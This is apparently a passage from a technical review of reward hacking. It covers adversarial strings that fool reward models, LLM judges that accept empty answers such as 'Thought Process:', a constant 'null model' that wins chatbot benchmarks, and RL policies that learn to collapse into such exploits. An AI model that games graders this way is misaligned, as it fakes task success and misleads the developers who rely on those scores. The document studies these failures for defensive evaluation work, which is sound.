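The two main studies looked at very different sets of possible answers, which may explain why they seem to disagree about what reward models score highest. Christian and colleagues' complete ranking covers at most 256,000 possible answers, many of which are ordinary words. The number of possible strings of 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has more than 10,000 digits, and almost none of those strings are readable. A single token can be a bad answer, but it is too short to be an elaborate exploit that combines hundreds of small increases in score.

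Tiwari and colleagues provide a more direct test of length, because they ran one search on one scorer with different numbers of added tokens. The average score of the flawed solutions, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed as follows:

| Added tokens | Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Skywork, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

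Extra length gives a search more tokens to adjust, but it doesn't always raise the score. It has a large effect on the smaller model, where the 100 tokens also raised scores on problems they weren't tuned on, from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger model's scores barely changed. A third scorer, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen, didn't give higher scores at any length.

The studies also differ in how much their searches favoured readable text. None of them required fluent text, but searching over single tokens is close to searching a dictionary. The tokens that worked on the smaller Skywork model were typically words like "Therefore" and "Thus" and bits of formatting, which belong in a mathematical solution. Zhang and colleagues deliberately moved their search away from natural language.

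Unlike a complete ranking, a search over longer strings can also fail because it stopped too early. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) allowed up to 512 rounds of edits per text, with 256 candidates in each round, because a smaller budget can make scorers look more robust than they are. The 7-billion-parameter models that resisted Tiwari and colleagues' search might not resist Zhang and colleagues' longer strings and full reinforcement learning.

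The studies also used different reward models. Christian and colleagues studied ten that were leading models in January 2025, and Zhang and colleagues attacked a later generation. Running the same search on one reward model at every length from 1 to 2,048 tokens would show when the highest-scoring outputs change from sensible words to nonsense. The existing results only suggest that the change happens beyond a couple of dozen tokens.

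### What a KL penalty rules out

A trained policy normally starts from fluent text, and a KL penalty holds it there. Christian and colleagues point out that their token rankings leave this out, and that it is unclear how the two interact. A standard formula, which they give in the 2026 paper, allows a rough estimate. If training fully maximises the reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the resulting policy is

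$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A high score multiplies an answer's original probability, so an answer that was nearly impossible needs an enormous score to become common. Comparing a gibberish string $g$ with an ordinary answer $a$, the gibberish becomes the more probable of the two only if

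$$r_g - r_a > \beta\,\big[\log \pi_0(a|x) - \log \pi_0(g|x)\big]$$

The gibberish in the second version of the attack has a 26.3-point lead. If $\beta$ is 0.05, one of the values in OpenAI's summarisation project (though on a different reward scale), and the ordinary answer has a log probability of −200, the gibberish needs a log probability above −726. Over 2,048 tokens, the original policy would have to give each next token a probability of about 70%. A fluent model might do so in a long stretch of pure repetition, but probably not for a mixture of Czech, code and punctuation.

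The protection weakens quickly as the penalty shrinks. At $\beta$ = 0.01, the gibberish would win if the original policy assigned its tokens a typical probability of 25% each. At 0.001, it would win even if the original policy assigned equal probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. The estimate also compares only two answers, and many different high-scoring strings could add up to a substantial probability.

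Zhang and colleagues needed a special set-up to reach this kind of gibberish, so ordinary training may never produce it, even with no penalty.

The KL penalty grows with the number of improbable tokens, so it discourages short oddities much less than long ones. Suppose the original policy answers "love" a third of the time and "sonder" once in a million. The difference in log probability is 12.7, so at $\beta$ = 0.05 "sonder" would need to score only 0.64 points higher to become the more common answer. On GRM-Gemma2-2B it scores about a third of a point lower than "LOVE", so "love" would remain more common. But the penalty for an opening phrase, a bold heading or a stock sentence is little larger than for one strange word, so a KL penalty that blocks 2,048 tokens of gibberish would hardly discourage these.

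Tiwari and colleagues' policies learned readable exploits of this kind. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model on competition problems, using the scores of two of their process reward models as rewards. With the small Skywork scorer, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. The policy wrote elaborate, mathematical-looking solutions that were wrong. When the researchers had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained policy scored 0.25, so wording accounted for about 43% of the gain from training.

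The Qwen-based scorer had resisted the search for adversarial tokens, but it failed when used to train a policy. Within 100 steps, the policy was getting a perfect score while solving none of the problems. Its entire answer had become "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which scored perfectly because the scorer checks for mistakes and the sentence contains none.

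## Graders and classifiers that give top marks to inputs without content

The step scorer that gave full marks to a single opening sentence made a mistake that other learned scorers have made since at least 2014. Image classifiers have labeled unrecognizable patterns with near certainty, essay graders have given top marks to machine-written nonsense, and LLM judges have marked a lone punctuation mark as a correct solution. These scorers all have a maximum score, so an input without content can tie with a good one but can't beat it.

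### Unrecognisable images

An image classifier divides a total probability of 100% among a fixed set of categories. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that would get nearly 100% in one category. They used LeNet, which recognises handwritten digits and was trained on 60,000 examples, and AlexNet, which recognises 1,000 kinds of object and was trained on 1.3 million photographs.

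Most of the searches used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random, scores them with the classifier and keeps the highest-scoring image so far for each category. In some runs the algorithm changed individual pixels, and the results look like television static. In others it changed a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns.

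| Classifier | What the search changed | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Individual pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| Objects | Individual pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Objects | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

For objects, the pixel search reached 99% confidence in only 45 of the 1,000 categories, despite running four times as long as the pattern search. The median pattern scored 88%, similar to what AlexNet gives real photographs. A third method, which followed the classifier's gradient, also reached 99.99% with mostly unrecognisable images.

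Even the pattern search did badly on dogs and cats, which make up many of the 1,000 categories. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may have been harder to fool here because it was trained on more images of dogs and cats than of other things. They also suggest that it may have been hard to find an image that scored high as a Japanese spaniel without also scoring high as a Blenheim spaniel.

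The second explanation follows from how a classifier computes its confidence. It gives each category $k$ a number $z_k$ and converts these into probabilities:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

As with the Bradley–Terry formula, adding the same amount to every $z$ doesn't change the result, so only the differences between them matter. If all the other categories are tied, 99.99% confidence requires the top $z$ to exceed the others by 11.4 with ten categories and by 16.1 with 1,000. The classifier has no "none of these" category, so 99.99% confidence means that the image fits one category far better than the others, but it may not fit any of them well.

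To score highly, an image needs only the features that separate its category from the rest. The evolved "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Many images repeat these features, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. The images score highly because they exaggerate real clues, which makes them more like the constant pleas for help in OpenAI's over-optimised summaries than the meaningless "thoghtwise".

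Some of these clues also work on other classifiers. When Nguyen and colleagues showed the evolved images to a second AlexNet that differed only in its random starting weights, it chose the same category for 64% of them. When the two networks had different designs, they chose the same category for 17% or 21% of the images, depending on which network the images had evolved for.

### Nonsense essays

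Automatic essay graders of the same period relied on features a program can measure, such as length, vocabulary and grammatical errors. Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at MIT, thought these had little to do with good writing. In 2014 he and a group of students built the BABEL Generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces a meaningless essay of grammatical sentences full of rare words.

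The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that year that MY Access!, a commercial grading product, gave a BABEL essay about privacy 5.4 out of 6, with high marks for "focus and meaning". Perelman also submitted BABEL essays to the online practice service for the GRE, the American graduate admissions test. The service's grader, e-rater, gave one of them 6 out of 6, the GRE's mark for a cogent and well-articulated analysis.

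The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which makes both the test and e-rater, replied that a person also reads every essay in the real GRE, and that a second person reads it if the two marks differ too much. Nitin Madnani, an ETS researcher, also argued that a student who included everything the program looks for would be writing well. The first reply is much stronger, because a human reader would immediately notice that a BABEL essay has no content. Madnani's argument is weaker because the features the program measures can appear without good writing, as they do in BABEL essays. In 2018, ETS researchers published a filter designed to flag these essays.

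### Near-empty answers marked correct

Developers often use LLM judges to check answers to mathematics and science questions. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and a model's response, and replies YES or NO. Unlike an exact text comparison, it can accept "1/2" when the reference answer is "0.5".

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a flaw in this approach when a training run went wrong. They were training a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the judge. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence rose sharply. When they then gave the model 5,000 new questions, it answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and nearly all the rest with openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct.

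The run's KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, didn't prevent the collapse. Such a penalty barely discourages a short stock opening.

Zhao and colleagues tested how common the flaw was by giving ten near-empty responses to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The responses were a blank space, punctuation marks and stock openings in several languages. None contained an answer, so a judge was wrong whenever it accepted one.

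| Judge | Accepted, average | Accepted, worst case | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
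| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

The last column comes from VerifyBench, a benchmark of real model answers. The larger Qwen model and o1 score less than two points apart on it, but the Qwen model accepted empty answers eleven times as often. A developer who chose a judge by its accuracy would not have seen this difference.

The rates behind these averages also vary widely between question sets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 58% of the problems in MATH, a set of school competition problems, but to none of the questions in a general-knowledge set. General-Verifier, which was trained specifically to check answers, has a low average rate but one of the highest worst-case rates.

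### Whether the judge answers the question itself

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges accept empty answers because they solve the problem themselves. They noticed that Claude 4 sometimes ignored the response and compared its own solution with the reference. If the two matched, it replied YES, even though the policy had contributed nothing.

They tested this by removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference. In a separate experiment, they let the smaller Qwen model reason before giving its verdict and took the majority vote of five attempts. The table shows how often each set-up accepted the near-empty responses. GSM8K contains primary-school arithmetic problems, and AIME contains much harder competition problems.

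| Questions | 72 billion, question shown | 72 billion, question removed | 7 billion, immediate verdict | 7 billion, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 87.6% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 51.6% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| General knowledge | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 34.6% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 23.9% |

On mathematics, removing the question almost eliminated the larger model's errors. The smaller model's results also fit the explanation that it outputs YES whenever it can reach the reference answer on its own. When allowed to reason, it accepted empty answers to most of the easy problems and very few of the hard ones.

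Other results don't fit. The larger Llama 3 accepted slightly more empty answers on AIME (89.1%) than on GSM8K (83.4%), though it should solve far fewer AIME problems. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the larger Qwen model still accepted half of the empty answers without the question in its prompt.

A judge that relies on its own view of the answer should also reject correct statements that contradict that view. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) reports this for two small judges, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2. When asked whether to accept claims that updated what they had learned in training, they rejected most of the genuine updates, even with a trusted source and a prompt stating that the source was correct.

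In a worked example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model doing step-by-step logic concluded from two facts that something was "controlled" but left out the rule connecting them. A formal checker rejected the step, while the LLM judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves. This is only one example, but it shows how a judge could credit an answer for content it doesn't contain.

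### One answer to every question

Judges in chatbot benchmarks usually have no reference answer. They compare two chatbots' replies or mark a single reply. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model" in three such benchmarks, all judged by GPT-4. The null model gave the same reply to every prompt, and the researchers had prepared that reply without seeing any of the benchmarks' prompts.

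| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified chatbot at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (mark out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The null model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 76.9% before the length adjustment, which the benchmark's designers had added to stop chatbots from winning with long answers. The null model's answer was short and meaningless, and the adjustment raised its win rate by ten points.

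Zheng and colleagues also tried constant replies that praised their own accuracy or asked for a high rating, but these won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful text confused GPT-4 about the layout of the comparison, so it could no longer distinguish one chatbot's words from the other's. Its score didn't depend on any real or apparent quality, which makes this a different failure from the acceptance of "Thought process:". Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce a text like this, which Zheng and colleagues built by hand and then refined with an automated search.

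### What current judges accept

Newer judges still accept empty answers, though far less uniformly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested judges in November 2026 on 471 mathematics problems with 14 kinds of response that contain no solution. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone symbol on 84.7% of the problems, but "Thought process:" on only 3.2% and almost nothing else. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind of response on at most 1.5% of problems, and xVerify, the smallest judge at half a billion parameters, on at most 0.4%.

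Both of the recent Qwen judges saw only the response and the reference, so Qwen3.6 can't have been solving the problems itself. It was also instructed to reject nonsensical answers. The older 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time here, but on only 12% of MATH problems in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, though neither experiment showed it the question. The two teams used different problems and worded the judge's instructions differently, which evidently matters a great deal, so a judge's acceptance rate with one prompt is a poor guide to its rate with another.

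Whether a policy finds the flaw is a separate matter. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded examples to expect in each training step, which is the number of answers per step (256) times the share of them with the pattern times the share of those that the judge accepts. In one run, 2.13% of the policy's answers claimed to have used an advanced method, and the judge accepted this claim 61% of the time. Another 0.59% claimed that a proof existed, which the judge accepted 90% of the time. The exposures are

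$$256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 256 \times 0.0059 \times 0.90 \approx 1.4$$

By step 60, the policy was exploiting the first claim. It did so before exploiting the second, although the judge accepted the second more readily. In all 12 runs of the main experiment that led to exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs.

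Lyu and colleagues had to plant these patterns in the policy's earlier training data. Without planting, their 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and no run led to exploitation within 300 steps. But Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed with nothing planted, so this result may not extend to other policies. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites another experiment in which five of ten training runs against a yes/no judge collapsed on MATH, mostly to empty outputs and within about 170 steps.

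Judges often err toward leniency on ordinary answers too. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60–65% of the errors of its three best small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. But one reward model in Gupta and Joshi's survey erred toward strictness, accepting only 2% of wrong answers and rejecting 39% of correct ones.

Judges that grade answers criterion by criterion against a rubric also tend to accept too much. The survey reports that a weak judge wrongly credited 19.8% of unmet criteria on science questions and wrongly refused 4.4% of met ones. On medical questions, the figures were 10.3% and 6.8%. During training, the share of the medical policy's newly credited criteria that it hadn't met rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such rise, but judges working without the rubric still preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78% of prompts. The policy was by then meeting the criteria,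 so the problem was probably what the rubric left out.

Scorers that mark each step of a solution are especially prone to overrating answers with little content. The overall mark is often the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. A good ten-step solution that gets 0.95 for every step therefore scores 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, while an answer consisting of one harmless introductory sentence can score 0.99. Using the lowest step mark instead of the product causes a milder version of the same problem, because each extra step is another chance of a low mark. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a small policy trained on a step scorer's marks fell from 71% to 31% accuracy on GSM8K.

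### Many answers tied at the maximum

A numerical reward model can put rubbish above a good answer, as it did with the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. A yes/no judge can only put the two level. This changes what a harder search does. Suppose a policy gets a question right with probability $a$, and the judge accepts right answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. The share of accepted answers that are right is

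$$\frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}$$

One LLM judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepted 83.8% of right answers and 33.6% of wrong ones on a set of mathematics problems. If the policy is right half the time, 71% of the accepted answers are right. Best-of-N must choose among them at random, so it is right about 71% of the time whether N is 10 or 10,000. Quality stops improving because the score doesn't distinguish between the accepted answers, whereas with a numerical reward model quality peaks and then falls. Ranking the answers by the judge's probability of saying YES would break the ties, but it would also create a new extreme for a search to exploit.

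This protection doesn't apply during training, because training changes what the policy writes. A policy that answers every question with an empty phrase the grader accepts gets the maximum reward without answering any question correctly.

The difficulty of the questions affects how quickly this can happen. Lyu and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares several answers to the same question. In a group of eight, if the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers, each accepted one is reinforced in proportion to

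$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer gets a weight of 2.47. If it accepts seven, each gets 0.35, and if it accepts all eight, each gets zero. On a question the policy usually gets wrong, an empty answer that is the only one to pass therefore counts seven times as much as one that passes alongside six real solutions. All the exploitation in the main experiment occurred on hard questions, in 12 of the 21 runs with planted patterns. None occurred in the 12 such runs on easy questions. The two sets of questions also differed in their mix of sources, but the result matches the formula. The risk is therefore greatest on the questions where a developer most needs the policy to improve.

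## Wrong programs that look better than right ones

A reader can reject gibberish or a lone punctuation mark at a glance. Programs are harder to judge because tidy, well-documented code can still return the wrong result, and often the only way to find out is to run it. Many of the failures described so far took unusual effort to produce, such as long training or a search outside ordinary text. Gui and colleagues instead took chat models' answers to ordinary prompts, ranked them by reward model score, and checked the top of the ranking against tests and answer keys. The highest-scoring answers were usually better than average and were worse only on coding tasks.

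### From score ranks to best-of-N quality

As in the calculation of KL divergence, let $u$ be an answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 to 1, so that the best-of-N winner's rank has density $N u^{N-1}$. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at rank $u$. If answers are simply right or wrong, $Q(u)$ is the share of them that are right. The winner's expected true quality is then

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

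This averages true quality over all ranks, giving more weight to the top ranks as N grows. At N = 1, all ranks have equal weight. At N = 64, the top 5% of answers have 96% of the weight, and the top 1% have 47%. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analysed best-of-N this way in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, before Gui and colleagues used the formula to check real reward models.

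This example uses a pool of four answers, two of them right. We draw N of the four without replacement and keep the one with the highest score. The answer with the $j$-th lowest score has probability $\binom{j-1}{N-1}/\binom{4}{N}$ of being kept. The last two columns give the expected quality of the kept answer for two reward models that rank the four answers differently. We write each ranking from lowest score to highest, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

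| N | Lowest wins | Second wins | Third wins | Highest wins | Quality for 0, 1, 1, 0 | Quality for 1, 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A standard benchmark would not distinguish these two reward models. Each pool has two right and two wrong answers, which make four right-wrong pairs. Both reward models score the right answer higher in two of those pairs, so both have an accuracy of 50%. But across all four answers, one reward model always scores a wrong answer highest, while the other always scores a right one highest.

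The formula also shows what one more sample is worth. A new sample changes the result only if it beats the best one so far. For it to jump over a particular rank $u$, all N earlier samples must lie below $u$, which has probability $u^N$, and the new one must lie above it, which has probability $1-u$. The gain is therefore

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\,dQ(u)$$

The weight $u^N(1-u)$ is largest at $u = N/(N+1)$. The change in quality from three samples to four therefore depends mostly on how $Q$ changes near the 75th percentile, and the change from 63 to 64 depends mostly on how it changes near the 98th. Extra samples never lower quality if $Q$ never falls, but if quality peaks at some $N$, we can use that $N$ to estimate where in the ranking the answers start getting worse.

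Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-N curve can't change direction more often than $Q$ does. Khalaf and colleagues go further and claim that the curve turns at most once for any measure of true quality. This is true if $Q$ turns at most once, but not in general. Suppose the lowest-scoring fifth of answers are all wrong, 80% of those between the 20th and 70th percentiles are right, 20% of those between the 70th and 99th are right, and the top 1% are all right. The chance that the selected answer is right is 47% at N = 1, rises to 48% at N = 2, falls to 30% at N = 8 and recovers to 58% at N = 64. So if quality falls as N grows, it may still recover at a larger N.

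### Top-score excess

Gui and colleagues check the top of the ranking directly with a measure we can call the top-score excess, which is the average true quality of the highest-scoring answers to a prompt minus the average for all answers to it. Their main version compares the top 4 of 32 answers with all 32 and averages the difference over prompts. If 16 of the 32 answers are right but only 1 of the top 4 is, the excess for that prompt is 25% − 50%, or −25 percentage points.

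When the excess is negative, a random pick from the whole pool is more likely to be right than a random pick from the top. Most top answers can still be right. If 70% of all answers and 65% of the top ones are right, the excess is −5 points. Like best-of-N, the measure uses only the order of the scores, so it can compare reward models with different scales.

### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

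The answers came from a public benchmark that Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. It covers general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), short Python exercises (MBPP-Plus) and following instructions exactly (IFEval). Each of its 2,555 prompts has 32 answers from a single model, either Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-4o mini. Unit tests, answer keys or rule checks determine whether each answer is right.

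Frick and colleagues mostly left out prompts for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, so the choice of answer matters a great deal on the prompts that remain. In ordinary use, a model's answers to a question are often all correct or all wrong, and then a reward model's choice among them can't change whether the result is correct. Average losses in ordinary use would therefore be smaller than the ones below.

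Thirteen reward models and five tasks make 65 combinations. In 59 of them, the top-score excess was not negative. The other six were all on the Python exercises:

| Reward model | Right program scored higher | Top-score excess (points) | Best N | Correctness lost from best N to N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
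| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

For the last four reward models, the best N is 1, which means picking a program at random. Given a right and a wrong program, each model scored the wrong one higher more than half the time. They therefore rank these programs backwards in general, not only at the highest scores. This differs from over-optimisation because selection doesn't help even at small N.

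Eurus is the only clear case of quality rising and then falling. It lost 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 10.0). If we count the top eight programs instead of the top four, its excess becomes slightly positive (+0.3), while the other five stay negative, so its problem seems to lie near the very top of the ranking. But Eurus was also poor at judging ordinary programs, and was right on only 53.7% of pairs. The losses for Skywork-Llama and InternLM2-1.8B could be due to chance, because Gui and colleagues tested many combinations. When they counted only the top two answers, one combination on GPQA also became slightly negative, so the finding that the effect is limited to code depends a little on the cut-off.

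Frick and colleagues had already noticed that many reward models over-optimise on this task. In the newer analysis, the same reward models mostly do well on the other four tasks, at least for N up to 32.

Larger reward models did better within some families. InternLM2-20B and Starling-34B had no negative excess on code, unlike smaller models in their families. *Themis* (2026), a study of reward models for code, also finds that larger models in the same family are better at recognising correct programs. Size alone isn't enough, though, since Nemotron had the problem despite being the largest of the thirteen, at 340 billion parameters.

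### Why code is different

Length is probably part of the explanation. The benchmark includes a scorer that rates answers only by length, with longer answers scoring higher. Given a right and a wrong answer, it scored the right one higher 48–52% of the time on the other four tasks but only 31% of the time on the Python exercises. The wrong program was usually the longer one, so a bias towards length pushes wrong answers up the ranking on this set of programs.

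The result for Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, which had extra training to remove several biases, supports this explanation. It chose the right program in 74% of pairs, the best result among the reward models and LLM judges in Frick and colleagues' main comparison. Athene-RM-70B, a far larger reward model, scored 68%, and Claude 3.5 scored 54% as a judge. But OffsetBias also differs from the others in its training data and base model, so we can't attribute its lead to the removal of a length bias.

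The crude scorer is also a real example of the problem in the four-answer pool. Its top-score excess was negative on all five tasks, including mathematics, where it chose the right answer in half of the pairs. The longest mathematics answers were worse than average, even though longer answers were in general no worse than shorter ones.

### What the high-scoring wrong programs look like

Gui and colleagues extracted the code from every answer and compared the wrong programs among the top four for their prompt with the other wrong programs. The table gives the median difference across the six reward models with a negative excess.

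| Feature | High-scoring wrong programs, compared with other wrong programs | Range across the six |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answer | 13% longer | 3% to 16% |
| Number of lines | 3.0 more | 0.4 to 3.9 |
| Text outside the code block | 12.8 points more common | 10.5 to 14.8 |
| Docstring (a built-in description of the function) | 2.9 points more common | 0.7 to 3.7 |
| Defines the function the prompt asked for | 2.1 points more common | 0 to 3.6 |
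| Valid Python | 1.8 points more common | 0.7 to 2.2 |
| Examples or assertions | 13.3 points less common | 11.2 to 21.7 |

These programs are polished. They run, define the right function and include a description of what it does, and an explanation often accompanies the code. As a made-up example, a function meant to find the second-largest number in a list could have all of this and still fail when the largest number appears twice. The mistake would not be obvious from how the program looks, whereas OpenAI's over-optimised summaries and the hotel review were visibly strange.

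Only the extra text and the missing examples are large differences. Frick and colleagues put a few test cases into the docstring of the starter code as examples, to make the exercises less ambiguous. An answer that contains examples may have copied them, and one without examples may have replaced the supplied docstring with its own. We therefore can't conclude that the high-scoring programs come from a policy that tests less thoroughly. The prompts also included an instruction to explain each part of the code in comments, but comments made up a slightly smaller share of the high-scoring wrong programs, so they don't explain the extra length.

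Gui and colleagues warn that these features are correlates, not causes. The six reward models scored the same programs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate experiments would be.

The table also compares high-scoring wrong programs only with low-scoring wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the high-scoring ones differ from right programs. High-scoring right programs may well have just as many docstrings and explanations. Polish can explain why wrong programs overtake right ones only if it is more common among the wrong ones, and the sole evidence for that is the crude scorer's result on length.

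A better test would be to remove the explanation and docstring from wrong programs and score them again, as in the experiments on edited chat answers. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports similar experiments on LLM judges, with code in Python, Java, JavaScript, C++ and Go. Superficial additions that didn't affect how the code ran could make a judge accept a wrong program it had rejected. Every judge tested was highly susceptible, and larger ones weren't reliably more robust. This is causal evidence that presentation can hide errors in code from LLM judges, but the experiments didn't cover reward models that give a numerical score.

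### The same reward model with a different policy

The results varied widely with the model that wrote the programs. Eurus had an average top-score excess of −1.4 points across four models. For programs by Llama 3 8B, the excess was +13.0 points, and quality at N = 32 was only 1.1 points below its peak. For programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the excess was −12.7 points, and quality at N = 32 was 17.8 points below its peak.

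The sign also changed with the policy for the other five reward models. A developer who tested Eurus only on Llama's programs would have concluded that it was safe to use, then lost nearly 18 points by using it on Claude's. Calling a reward model good or bad at code without naming the policy is misleading.

One possible reason is that long, well-presented programs are more often right when one model writes them and more often wrong when another does. A reward model that favours presentation would then help with the first model and do harm with the second, even though it scores both in the same way. Checking how length and presentation relate to correctness, separately for each model that writes programs, would test this.

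### Newer reward models for code

The 13 reward models and the four policies date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the reward models were built for general chat. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model trained for code. On programs by Qwen3-8B-Base, that model scored the right program higher in 87.9% of pairs, compared with 53.7% for the best of the six reward models in the table. The highest-scoring program in each group was right 79.8% of the time. That figure alone doesn't give the top-score excess, which also depends on how many of the programs were right overall. The two studies also used different exercises and policies. Still, the 34-point gap in pair accuracy suggests that reward models don't have to rank programs backwards.

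General reward models may still judge code poorly. *Themis* finds "glaring limitations" in how existing reward models score whether code works, and finds that their scores for qualities such as efficiency and security are often no better than random. The paper's own largest model, trained on comparisons covering several such criteria, did best on all of them.

### Mathematics answers scored without the question

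Gui and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on mathematics, with many more answers per prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems from MATH and 1,319 primary-school problems from GSM8K. Four reward models then scored every answer with and without the question. Three were smaller models from the same family as the Skywork model that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers, and the fourth was the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reward model.

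With the question in their input, none of the reward models showed a statistically clear fall in correctness at any N up to 256. This includes the Skywork models, so a reward model family that is very easy to exploit by deliberate search can still be safe for choosing among ordinary answers.

Only one condition failed clearly. When Tulu scored the competition answers without the questions, correctness peaked at about N = 4 and fell by 6.0 points by N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The excess among its top 1% of answers went from +5.4 points to −3.1. A peak at such a small N means the answers started getting worse around the 75th percentile of scores, so the problem affected much of the top quarter, not just a few extreme answers.

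In this failing condition, Tulu's top answers were about 3% shorter than the others, had fewer equations, and were 2.6 points less likely to put the final result in the required box. Shortness can't fully explain the failure, because the top answers were also about 2% shorter when Tulu was given the question, and those answers were better than average. The use of boxes changed more clearly, with top answers 8.4 points more likely to have one when Tulu was given the question.

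The experiment marks an answer as right if its boxed result matches the key. An answer with sound reasoning but no box can therefore count as wrong, and such answers may account for part of the 3.1-point shortfall.

### Masked and shuffled questions

It would be natural to conclude that Tulu failed because it couldn't see the question, but two further tests on the same answers argue against this. In one, a short note saying that the question had been omitted took the question's place. In the other, every answer came with a question from a different problem. Gui and colleagues ran both tests on Tulu and on the largest of the three Skywork models, which has 4 billion parameters:

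| What the reward model saw | Tulu, pair accuracy | Tulu, top 1% excess (points) | Skywork, pair accuracy | Skywork, top 1% excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 81.2% | +8.4 |
| Answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 | 79.9% | +10.1 |
| Note in place of the question | 69.8% | +4.9 | 79.2% | +8.9 |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | +2.3 | 63.9% | +0.5 |

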